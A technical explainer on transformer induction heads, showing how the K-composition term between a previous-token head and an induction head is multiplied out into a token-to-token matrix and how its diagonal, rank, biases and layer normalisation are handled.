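# Reading an induction head's K-composition term as a token-to-token matrix

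## What does an induction head do, and which parts of a transformer does it use?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues text which has already appeared in the model's input. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the input contains token A followed by B, and A later appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* while reverse-engineering very small transformers, and most later work keeps their framework and vocabulary. Interest grew when Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads may account for most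 of large models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text, though they describe their evidence for the largest models as mainly correlational.

The rule "A B ... A, so B" applies whatever A and B are, so an induction head differs from a stored table of which words tend to follow which. For that reason, Olsson and colleagues define the heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task exactly. The correct output at position $i$ is the token right after the last earlier occurrence of the token at $i$, or a blank symbol if there is no earlier occurrence. The trained heads that Elhage and colleagues studied do something close to this. When the current token is new, they attend to a special token at the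 start of the text and have little effect.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A model with a vocabulary of $n_{\text{vocab}}$ tokens can represent the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $t_i$, a column of $n_{\text{vocab}}$ numbers with a 1 at that token's index and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of $d_{\text{model}}$ entries per token, so $W_E t_i$ is the column for the token at position $i$. In the typical model of Elhage and colleagues, $d_{\text{model}}$ is 768 and the vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens.

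This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector $x_i$ that the model keeps at each position $i$. Every attention head reads the vector through a linear map and adds its output to it without overwriting the earlier contents. A later head can therefore still read the original embedding and what earlier heads added. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformers with hand-chosen weights, likens the arrangement to a simple program in which each layer fills in a few empty variables that every later layer can read.

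A trained model has no such labelled variables. If we rotated the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model's predictions would stay the same. A single coordinate of $x_i$ therefore has no meaning of its own, and a matrix that acts on the residual stream is hard to interpret by looking at its entries. Tokens do have a fixed meaning, which is the main reason to translate such matrices back into tokens.

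A transformer also needs information about word order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, adds a position vector to each embedding. Elhage and colleagues add position vectors only when a head computes where to attend, so the residual stream never receives one directly. The formulas below leave position out.

### Where to look and what to copy

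An attention head moves information between positions. At each destination position $i$ it assigns a weight to every source position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then brings over a weighted mixture of what it reads at those sources. Four matrices define the head. $W_Q$ turns the destination's residual stream into a query and $W_K$ turns each source's residual stream into a key, both of length $d_{\text{head}}$ (often 64). The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$:

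$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The second form shows that the score depends on the query and key only through their combination, the QK matrix, which takes two residual-stream vectors and returns one number. The divisor is there to help training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$. They suspected that the resulting large scores would make the gradient through the next step, the softmax, almost zero.

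Since the model must predict each token from earlier ones only, a causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever the source comes after the destination. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i .$$

Only differences between scores at the same destination affect attention, because the softmax cancels any constant added to all the scores. The differences must be fairly large for one source to receive most of the attention. If one source scores 5 above each of 100 others, it receives $e^5/(e^5+100)$, or about 60% of the attention. With a difference of 10, it receives 99.5%.

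The other two matrices determine what the head copies. $W_V$ reads a value from each source and $W_O$ writes the weighted sum of values into the residual stream at the destination:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, the OV matrix determines what it copies from them, and one can study either without the other. Both are $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ matrices, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add.

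### Why a single layer falls short

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains that position's own token and nothing about its neighbours. In the sequence "A B ... A", the key at B therefore depends on B but not on the token before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes B and the second A as initially having no shared information. The head could easily attend from the second A to the first, since they match, but it would then copy A rather than B.

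The right continuation of "A B C D A" is B, and that of "C B A D A" is D. Both strings contain the same five tokens and have the same last token. Without position information, a first-layer head computes the same scores and returns the same output for both, so it must get at least one wrong. Adding position vectors does not change the weight on B relative to the weight on D, because B is second in both strings and D is fourth. Only the contributions of the earlier A and of C can differ.

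A large enough one-layer model could exploit those remaining differences on short inputs, but Sanford and colleagues prove that the model must grow with the input length. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task on sequences of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. This holds even for an alphabet of three symbols, whatever the position encoding.

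Their proof converts the transformer into a messaging scheme. Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. She has to send at least $k$ bits because she does not know which one he needs. To turn this into an induction task, Bob the places a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of Alice's other bits, and the string ends with another question mark. Solving the induction task at the last position gives Bob his bit. In a one-layer model, however, the softmax sum splits into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that depends only on Bob's, and Alice can summarise hers in a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. So $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $k$, which is about half the length of the string. With a second layer, the sum no longer splits this way, because the first layer has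 already mixed neighbouring tokens. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$.

The theorem describes how model size must grow with context length, and it rules out less at practical sizes than its title suggests. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of these three values is roughly 147,000. That is far more than a context of 2,048 tokens, so the bound alone does not rule the model out. Evidence that one layer falls short at such sizes has to come from training results. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built sequences in which certain tokens are always followed by the same token within a sequence, but by a different one in the next sequence. Their two-layer model predicted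 these following tokens with 95% to over 99% accuracy, depending on the variant, while a one-layer model reached about 55%.

One-layer models learn a cruder form of copying instead of induction. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in these models attend to tokens that could plausibly come next according to general statistics, and raise the probability of those tokens. Such a head cannot look up which token followed the current one the last time it appeared.

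### Two heads in two layers

A first-layer head, the previous-token head, adds the missing information at B before the induction head runs. It attends mainly one position back, which it can do from position alone. At B it therefore attends mainly to A, and its OV matrix adds a transformed copy of A's embedding to the residual stream at B. The vector at B then represents both B itself and the fact that the preceding token was A.

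The induction head is in the second layer. At the second A, it computes a query from the current token and compares it with keys that contain what the previous-token head wrote at each source position. The key at B matches because it records that A came before B, so the head attends strongly to B. Its OV matrix then copies B in a form that raises B's probability as the next token. Olsson and colleagues describe this as attending to tokens "based on what happened before them, rather than their own content".

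The string ACABDACDCA, an example from *The Transformer Cookbook*, shows the records at work:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |

At position 10 the current token is A. The recorded previous token is A at positions 2, 4 and 7, which hold the tokens C, B and C. The exact rule uses only the latest match, so it returns C from position 7. An ordinary softmax head that scores positions only by whether they match would weight the three matches equally, giving C twice as much weight as B. The hand-built version needs an extra term that favours later positions to break the tie.

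Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote. (An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries or values, which they call Q-composition and V-composition.) The previous-token head's OV matrix may have moved the record at B to a quite different part of the residual stream, so the record need not resemble A's embedding. The induction head's QK matrix only has to give a high score to the pair of A's embedding and the transformed copy of A, for nearly every token A in the vocabulary. This condition depends only on the weights, and one way to check it is to multiply the right matrices together. B's own embedding also contributes to the key at B, and therefore to the score.

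Larger trained models appear to depend on the same pairing. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing the previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, two open models with about a billion parameters each, reduced the models' accuracy on synthetic repeated sequences from only 4% and 1%, respectively, to zero. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) finds that in a small two-layer model, previous-token heads appear in the first layer and induction heads in the second as the training loss drops.

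An induction head can also be built using "pointer arithmetic" instead of K-composition with a previous-token head. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series that published the framework, offers exercises in building this version by hand. At the second A, the first head attends to the earlier A and copies its position. The second head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works only if heads can copy position vectors from the residual stream, which the models of Elhage and colleagues do not directly allow.

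### Why the analysis uses attention-only models

Standard transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, small networks that process each position separately and apply a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers. In their model, once the first layer's attention weights are fixed, every step from the one-hot tokens to the second layer's input is a matrix multiplication or an addition. The second layer's attention scores can therefore be expanded into a sum with one term for each path from tokens to score, which a nonlinear function in the middle of a path would prevent.

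Omitting the MLP layers seems to matter little for induction itself. Muşat and colleagues also left them out of their two-layer model, calling them neither necessary nor useful for the task. But the omission is a serious restriction for language models in general, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues consider it a major weakness of their work.

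They also set aside two smaller complications. Biases, the constants that many models add after each multiplication, can go into the weights if one dimension of the residual stream always equals 1. Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each head reads it, mostly folds into the neighbouring matrices but leaves a scaling factor that varies from position to position. A product of weights therefore gives the size of a score only up to that factor.

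### Notation and shapes

Vectors are columns, and matrices multiply them from the left, as in Elhage and colleagues. The superscripts "prev" and "ind" mark the previous-token head and the induction head, so $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous-token head's OV matrix and $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}$ is the induction head's QK matrix.

| Symbol | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $t_i$ | $n_{\text{vocab}}$ | One-hot vector for the token at position $i$ |
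| $W_E$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times n_{\text{vocab}}$ | Embedding, one column per token |
| $x_i$ | $d_{\text{model}}$ | Residual stream at position $i$ |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | Query, key and value weights of one head |
| $W_O$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ | Output weights of one head |
| $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | QK matrix: destination on the left, source on the right |
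| $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | OV matrix: from what the head reads to what it writes |
| $s_{ij}$, $A_{ij}$ | single numbers | Score and attention weight, destination $i$ to source $j$ |

Other conventions are common. Bietti and colleagues put the key side first, which transposes the QK matrix. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of analysis, treats vectors as rows, so the same QK matrix appears as $W_Q W_K^\top$.

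## How is the token-to-token matrix built from the weights?

We can check the K-composition condition for every pair of tokens at once by multiplying the weights along the path through both heads into a single matrix, M. Its rows stand for the current token and its columns for the token that the previous-token head recorded.

### From the first layer to the second-layer score

Adding the output of each first-layer head $h$ to the token's embedding gives the residual stream at position $j$ after layer one:

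$$x_j = W_E t_j + \sum_h \sum_{m \le j} A^h_{jm}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_m .$$

The induction head computes $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} x_j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Since $x_i$ and $x_j$ are both sums, this product expands into one term for each pairing of a piece of $x_i$ with a piece of $x_j$. K-composition with the previous-token head is the pairing of the current token's own embedding, on the query side, with what the previous-token head wrote at the source, on the key side. (Other pairings, such as the current token with the source token itself, add their own terms to the same score.) Written out, the K-composition term is

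$$(W_E t_i)^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \sum_{m \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jm} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_m \;=\; \sum_{m \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}\; t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E \right) t_m .$$

The attention weights are single numbers, so they can move to the front. The matrix in parentheses contains no positions and no tokens of the text, and this is the K-composition matrix:

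$$M = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

A one-hot vector on each side of a matrix picks out one entry. If $M[t_i, t_m]$ denotes the entry in the row of the token at $i$ and the column of the token at $m$, the contribution to the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{m \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}\, M[t_i, t_m] .$$

Suppose that the first head attends exactly one position back, so that $A^{\text{prev}}_{j,j-1} = 1$ and every other weight at $j$ is 0. The sum then reduces to the single entry $M[t_i, t_{j-1}]$. This entry is in the current token's row and the column of the token before the source, so large diagonal entries make the sum large when those two tokens are the same.

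Trained heads are less exact. The previous-token head in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues also gives some attention to the token at its own position and to the token two back. Suppose the text contains "C A B D", the current token is a later A, and the first head at B puts 0.8 of its attention on A, 0.15 on B itself and 0.05 on C. If $M[A,A]$ is 100 and the other entries in that row are 0, the weighted sum at B is 80, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a contribution of 10. At D, the same pattern puts 0.05 on A, for a contribution of about 0.6. The induction head still attends far more to B than to D, but each contribution is a weighted average of entries from several columns of M.

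The first position has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, so the first head gives it a weight of 1 and the formula returns $M[t_i, t_1]$, as if the first token had preceded itself. A special start token avoids a false match here because it does not occur again in the text.

### The notation $\text{Id} \otimes A \otimes W$

Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$, where $h_{-1}$ is the previous-token head. It is one case of the general form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$, which covers every term in the expansion. In indices, the general form contributes

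$$\sum_{p \le i} \sum_{m \le j} (A_q)_{ip}\, (A_k)_{jm}\, W[t_p, t_m]$$

to the score between destination $i$ and source $j$. The symbol $\otimes$, a tensor product, indicates that the three factors act on different indices. $A_q$ moves information between positions before it enters the query, and $A_k$ does the same for the key. $W$ is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix that turns a pair of tokens into a number.

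For K-composition, $A_q$ is the identity matrix, which leaves only $p = i$, so the query comes from the current token alone. $A_k$ is the previous-token head's attention pattern and $W$ is M. The full object needs six indices (a position and a token on each side going in, a destination and a source coming out), which makes the notation look harder than the calculation is. For one particular text, it reduces to ordinary matrices. Let $T$ have one row per position, each row being that position's one-hot vector. The contributions for all destinations and sources, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, are

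$$T M T^\top (A^{\text{prev}})^\top .$$

The product $T M T^\top$ compares the token at each position with the token at every other position. If the previous-token head attends exactly one position back, multiplying by $(A^{\text{prev}})^\top$ on the right moves each column one place to the right. The comparison with token A therefore moves from A's column to the column of B, the token after it.

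### What is fixed and what depends on the text

M is fixed once training ends, but the pattern $A^{\text{prev}}$ is different for every text, and the contribution to the score depends on both. A large entry $M[A,A]$ has no effect on a text in which the first head attends elsewhere. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) draws the same distinction for products of weights in general. These products show which channels the weights permit, while running the model on text shows how much those channels are used.

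The attention pattern also complicates the algebra, because the first layer computes it from the tokens through a softmax, so $x_j$ as a whole is not a linear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues freeze the attention patterns by imagining two runs of the model on the same text, saving every attention weight in the first run and using the saved values in the second. With these weights held constant, $x_j$ is linear in the tokens. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) also shows this by drawing the attention layer as a network of matrices.

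On the text that supplied the frozen attention pattern, all the terms together give exactly the score that the model computed. Freezing becomes an approximation when we change a token but keep the old pattern. Suppose we replace the first A in "A B ... A" with E. With the pattern frozen, the contribution at B changes from mostly $M[A,A]$ to mostly $M[A,E]$. The real model would recompute the first head's attention, and its weight on the preceding position might fall from 0.8 to 0.6 because E attracts less attention. M alone predicts the effect of such changes best when the first head attends purely by position, because changing a token then leaves its attention pattern the same.

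### Shapes, rank and memory

The product is easiest to follow from the right, one multiplication at a time. The shapes below are for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $d_{\text{model}} = 768$ and $d_{\text{head}} = 64$.

| Product so far | Shape | What column $b$ contains |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × 50,000 | Embedding of token $b$ |
| $W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E$ | 64 × 50,000 | Value that the previous-token head reads from $b$ |
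| $W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E$ | 768 × 50,000 | What that head writes one position later |
| $W_K^{\text{ind}} W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E$ | 64 × 50,000 | What this record adds to the induction head's key |
| $(W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top W_K^{\text{ind}} W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E$ | 768 × 50,000 | Direction in the residual stream that gets a high score from the query side |
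| $M$ | 50,000 × 50,000 | Score of every current token against a record of $b$ |

The product $W_K^{\text{ind}} W_O^{\text{prev}}$ connects the two heads and is only 64 × 64. Elhage and colleagues call products of this kind virtual weights because they act like direct connections between two layers, although the model never stores them. Heads can be compared at this stage without the embeddings. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures how much the subspaces of two heads overlap, but notes that this cannot capture relationships between tokens. Multiplying by $W_E$ on both sides gives a token-to-token matrix. For a first-layer head, this matrix is $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, which *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses as a starting point for its spectral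 analysis. M has the same form with an OV matrix inserted.

M has 2.5 billion entries, or 10 GB at four bytes each. Its rank is at most 64, however, because the chain passes through a space of 64 dimensions. We can therefore store it as two thin matrices:

$$M = Q^\top K, \qquad Q = W_Q^{\text{ind}} W_E, \qquad K = W_K^{\text{ind}} W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E .$$

$Q$ and $K$ are each 64 × 50,000, so together they hold 6.4 million numbers and take up about 26 MB. They are also easier to interpret than the chain of six matrices. Column $a$ of $Q$ is the query that token $a$ produces from its embedding, and column $b$ of $K$ is the part of a key that records $b$ as the previous token. The entry $M[a,b]$ is the dot product of these two columns.

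M has rank 64, so it can't be close to a 50,000 × 50,000 identity matrix, which has full rank. But every diagonal entry could still be the largest in its row. If each token had its own direction in the 64-dimensional space, and its query and its record were both the unit vector in that direction, every diagonal entry would be 1 and all others would be smaller. The low rank means many off-diagonal entries can't be zero, so tokens with similar directions will partly match each other.

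Most questions about M don't require the whole matrix. The diagonal takes 50,000 dot products of length 64. To find the largest entry in each row, one can transpose 1,000 columns of $Q$ and multiply them by $K$, which gives 1,000 full rows of M in a 200 MB block. One can then save each row's diagonal entry and largest other entry, and discard the block before computing the next. Fifty blocks cover the vocabulary and take 160 billion multiplications in total, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second or less.

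Computing the eigenvalues takes even less work, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $Q^\top K$ are also those of the 64 × 64 matrix $K Q^\top$. If $K Q^\top v = \lambda v$, multiplying both sides by $Q^\top$ shows that $Q^\top v$ is an eigenvector of $Q^\top K$ with the same $\lambda$. The TransformerLens class *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* stores a matrix as two factors and uses this identity. According to its documentation, the full product can use a lot of graphics memory.

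Reversing the factors of a product is safe for calculating eigenvalues and the trace, but it can change the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, a column $(1, 0)^\top$ times a row $(0, 1)$ gives a 2 × 2 matrix of norm 1, while the row times the column gives 0. Elhage and colleagues' software mistakenly reversed a product when calculating this norm, which affected a diagram of how strongly heads compose. The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

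A correct shortcut for the norm of M is to take the square root of the trace of $(QQ^\top)(KK^\top)$, where both products are 64 × 64. Wang uses similar factored forms to score every pair of components in a model. For Pythia-6.9B, these forms reduce the computation per pair of heads by a factor of 1,024, and calculating all the scores takes 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Row vectors and misplaced transposes

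In the row-vector convention, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* follows, the OV matrix becomes $W_V W_O$. If a tilde marks matrices stored this way, each is the transpose of its counterpart above, and the same M is

$$M = \left(\tilde W_E \tilde W_Q^{\text{ind}}\right) \left(\tilde W_E \tilde W_V^{\text{prev}} \tilde W_O^{\text{prev}} \tilde W_K^{\text{ind}}\right)^\top .$$

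The first factor holds one query per row, and the second, before it is transposed, holds one recorded key per row. Wang's paper mixes the two styles by storing $W_V$ with $d_{\text{model}}$ rows but applying the OV matrix to column vectors, so it writes the OV matrix as $W_O W_V^\top$. Checking the shapes is therefore safer than relying on the names.

In the row convention, it is tempting to write the chain in the order in which information flows, starting with the earlier token. This produces $M^\top$, with previous tokens on the rows and current tokens on the columns. The matrix is square either way, so the code runs without an error. The diagonal, the trace and the eigenvalues also come out the same, and a check based on any of these will not catch the swap. Comparisons within a row do change. Take

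$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 5 & 6 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Each diagonal entry of M is the largest in its row, so the highest-scoring record for each current token is the record of that same token. In the transpose, the first row is $(4, 5)$, and its diagonal entry is not the largest. Each row of the transpose contains the scores that different current tokens give to one record. The softmax compares sources for one current token, so the rows of M are the relevant ones.

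A worse mistake is to transpose only the QK matrix inside the chain. This puts the previous-token head's output into the induction head's query instead of its key, which turns K-composition into Q-composition. The resulting matrix is different, and its diagonal generally differs too.

Test sequences that repeat exactly can hide an error in direction. Taylor builds a toy induction head in code and runs it on six random vectors repeated three times. As printed, the code applies the one-position shift to the destination instead of the source, so it compares each source token with the token after the destination, which a causal model cannot access. When the sequence repeats exactly, this comparison finds matches at the same positions as the correct one, so the plot looks like a correct induction pattern. A text such as "A B ... A X", where a different token follows the second A, would expose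 the error. To check the direction of M itself, it's enough to choose two different tokens $a$ and $b$, compute the query for $a$ and the recorded key for $b$ separately, and check that their dot product is $M[a,b]$ and not $M[b,a]$.

### Biases

With biases, the induction head's score before scaling is $(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K)$. The key bias $b_K$ contributes the same amount at every source for a given destination, so the softmax cancels it. The query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_Q^\top K$, a row of 50,000 numbers, to every row of M along the path through the previous-token head. This raises the scores of some previous tokens relative to others, whatever the current token is. If the differences are large, they can change which entry is the largest in a row, so one should add $b_Q^\top K$ before drawing conclusions about a model with query biases.

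Biases in the first layer mostly drop out on the key side. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its value bias adds the same vector at every position, and TransformerLens folds this bias into the layer's output bias. In the induction head's keys, the constant vector adds the same score to every source position, which the softmax cancels. The vector also enters the queries, where it acts like an additional query bias.

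### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual-stream vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. *further comments*, a set of notes that accompanies TransformerLens, covers each step in turn. Subtracting the mean is linear, since it removes the component along the all-ones direction. The gain is a diagonal matrix, and the learned bias is added to the biases above. These three steps can all be folded into the weights that read the stream. Division by $\sigma$ cannot, because it is nonlinear, as doubling the input also doubles $\sigma$ and leaves the output unchanged.

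If $M'$ is the K-composition matrix after folding, the contribution to the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma^{(2)}_i\, \sigma^{(2)}_j} \sum_{m \le j} \frac{A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}}{\sigma^{(1)}_m}\, M'[t_i, t_m] ,$$

where the superscripts (1) and (2) mark the standard deviations at the inputs to the first and second layers. The three scales have different consequences.

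If no position vector enters the residual stream, $\sigma^{(1)}_m$ depends only on the token at $m$, so we can divide each column of $M'$ by its token's scale once. Elhage and colleagues do the equivalent by normalising every embedding in advance for the first layer. For $M$, this applies only to the embedding on the right of the chain, because the current token's embedding reaches the second layer without passing through the first layer's normalisation.

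The scale at the destination, $\sigma^{(2)}_i$, is the same for every source, so it can't change which source scores highest. It does change the differences between scores, and therefore how sharply the head attends. This makes diagonal entries from different rows hard to compare. If $M'[A,A]$ is 20 and $M'[B,B]$ is 10, the head does not necessarily match A twice as strongly as B. Elhage and colleagues point out more generally that QK weights for different queries are not comparable, and that there is no obviously right way to normalise them.

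The scale at the source, $\sigma^{(2)}_j$, can change which of two sources contributes more. An entry of 12 at a source with scale 1.5 contributes 8, while an entry of 9 at a source with scale 1 contributes 9. The scale depends on everything in the residual stream at $j$, including the source token and the outputs of all first-layer heads, so it cannot be computed from the weights of the two heads alone. Small differences between entries in a row of M are therefore unreliable, but a diagonal entry several times larger than its competitors would still contribute the most under any ordinary variation in scale.

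Terms within one score are easier to compare because they share both second-layer scales. For example, the K-composition term and the term that directly compares the current token with the source token have the same $\sigma^{(2)}_i$ and $\sigma^{(2)}_j$. Only the K-composition term also passes through the first layer's normalisation, so its columns need correcting for $\sigma^{(1)}$ before the two terms are compared.

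The decomposition of the score is still exact when the scales are recorded from an actual run. Predicting the effect of removing a term is harder, because removing a head's output also changes $\sigma$. According to the TransformerLens notes, treating the scale as constant is mostly acceptable unless the circuit makes up a good fraction of the residual stream's norm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error from this assumption for a related quantity, each attention head's direct effect on the prediction of the correct next token. In GPT-2 Small, estimates with a constant scale differed from the true effect of removing the head by 49% of that effect's average size. This figure concerns the last normalisation in the model and not attention scores, so it doesn't give an error for M, but it is large enough that I would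 not trust a constant scale without checking it.

Baroni and colleagues also got around the problem by replacing the varying scale with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2 and fine-tuning the models for 300 to 800 steps. Their loss on filtered text ended up only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. In the fine-tuned models, the scales in the formula for M are constants, and the estimates for individual heads match the true effects exactly. These models have similar but not identical internals to the originals, so a matrix computed from one version is only indirect evidence about the other.

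## Why does a large diagonal mean matching against the previous token?

The diagonal entry $M[A,A]$ is the score that the induction head gives to a record of A when the current token is also A. M contains no positions, so this entry alone can't tell us where in a text the head will attend. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. At every source position, the first-layer head attends to the position just before it.
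2. That head's OV matrix preserves token identity, so different tokens leave records that lead to different keys.
3. The induction head's query carries the current token.
4. The diagonal entry is the largest in the current token's row: $M[a,a] > M[a,b]$ for every $b \neq a$.

With an exact previous-token head, the score of source $j$ at destination $i$ is $M[t_i, t_{j-1}]/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. All sources for a given destination share the same current token $t_i$, so their scores come from a single row of $M$. The largest entry in that row is on the diagonal, so the highest score goes to the sources whose preceding token equals the current one. In "A B ... A", that source is B.

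If M satisfies the diagonal condition for every token, the tokens must also have distinct records and distinct queries. If tokens $b$ and $c$ left the same record, their columns would be identical and $M[b,b]$ would equal $M[b,c]$. If they produced the same query, their rows would be identical, and the two rows could not both have their largest entry on the diagonal. M alone does not establish that the first head attends one position back, or that the current token's embedding dominates the query. Checking either requires running the model. The K-composition term must also outweigh the other terms in the score, such as the direct comparison with the source token. Taylor makes this point about a hand-built induction head, where the other paths through the model have to be suppressed.

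Bietti and colleagues give an explicit set of weights that nearly meets all the conditions. Their first head copies tokens through a random matrix, so the record of A is nearly orthogonal to A's own embedding. Identity survives anyway, because the records of different tokens are also nearly orthogonal to one another. If $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$, their induction head has

$$W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} = \sum_a e_a \left( W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_a \right)^\top ,$$

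which pairs each embedding with the remapped copy of itself. Multiplying out the chain gives

$$M[a,b] = \sum_c \left( e_a^\top e_c \right) \left( W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_c \right)^\top \left( W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_b \right) .$$

Each factor is close to 1 when its two tokens are the same and close to 0 otherwise, so M is close to the identity. Their model has enough dimensions for this, with 128 for a vocabulary of 65 characters.

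### What goes wrong without each premise

The same weights in M can produce different attention patterns, depending on where the first head attends. If the first head attends two positions back, then in "A B C ... A" the induction head attends to C instead of B, because C holds the record of A. If the first head attends to its own position, the induction head attends to copies of A.

If the first head's OV matrix loses token identity, the match becomes coarser. For example, if the head recorded only that the previous token was an animal, $M[\text{cat},\text{cat}]$ would equal $M[\text{cat},\text{dog}]$, and after "cat" the induction head would attend equally to tokens that had followed "cat" or "dog".

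Masked diffusion models show what happens when the query cannot carry the current token. These models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and every hidden position has the same embedding, that of a mask token. All blanks would therefore use the same row of M. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of this kind and found that the matching moves to the neighbours. First-layer heads write the previous token and the next token into each position, including the blank. Later heads then compare records with records. For the previous-token pathway, the relevant matrix has an OV matrix on each side:

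$$W_E^\top \left(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

A large diagonal here means that the token before the blank matches the token before the source. To test the previous-token and next-token pathways separately, Catruna and Radoi placed a blank between X and Y in a text that also contained "X A Q" and "J B Y". The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

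A head's query can also contain a position instead of a token, as in the pointer-arithmetic version of induction, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes as Q-composition. Such a head could do induction without any diagonal in M.

Even when the query carries the current token, it may also carry information about earlier tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tested a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens on random sequences of the form "A X B ... C X D ... A X". Both B and D follow an X, so M gives them the same score, but the model gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. A second first-layer head in this model spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens. B probably gets more probability because the induction head also compares this head's output in the query with its output in the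 key. The gap between B and D shrank as the repeated stretch grew, and it disappeared when the stretch reached six tokens.

The remaining failure comes from M itself. If the largest entry in A's row were in C's column, the head would attend to the token after C. This matters only when C is in the text, because the softmax covers only the sources present, not all 50,000 columns.

### A worked example

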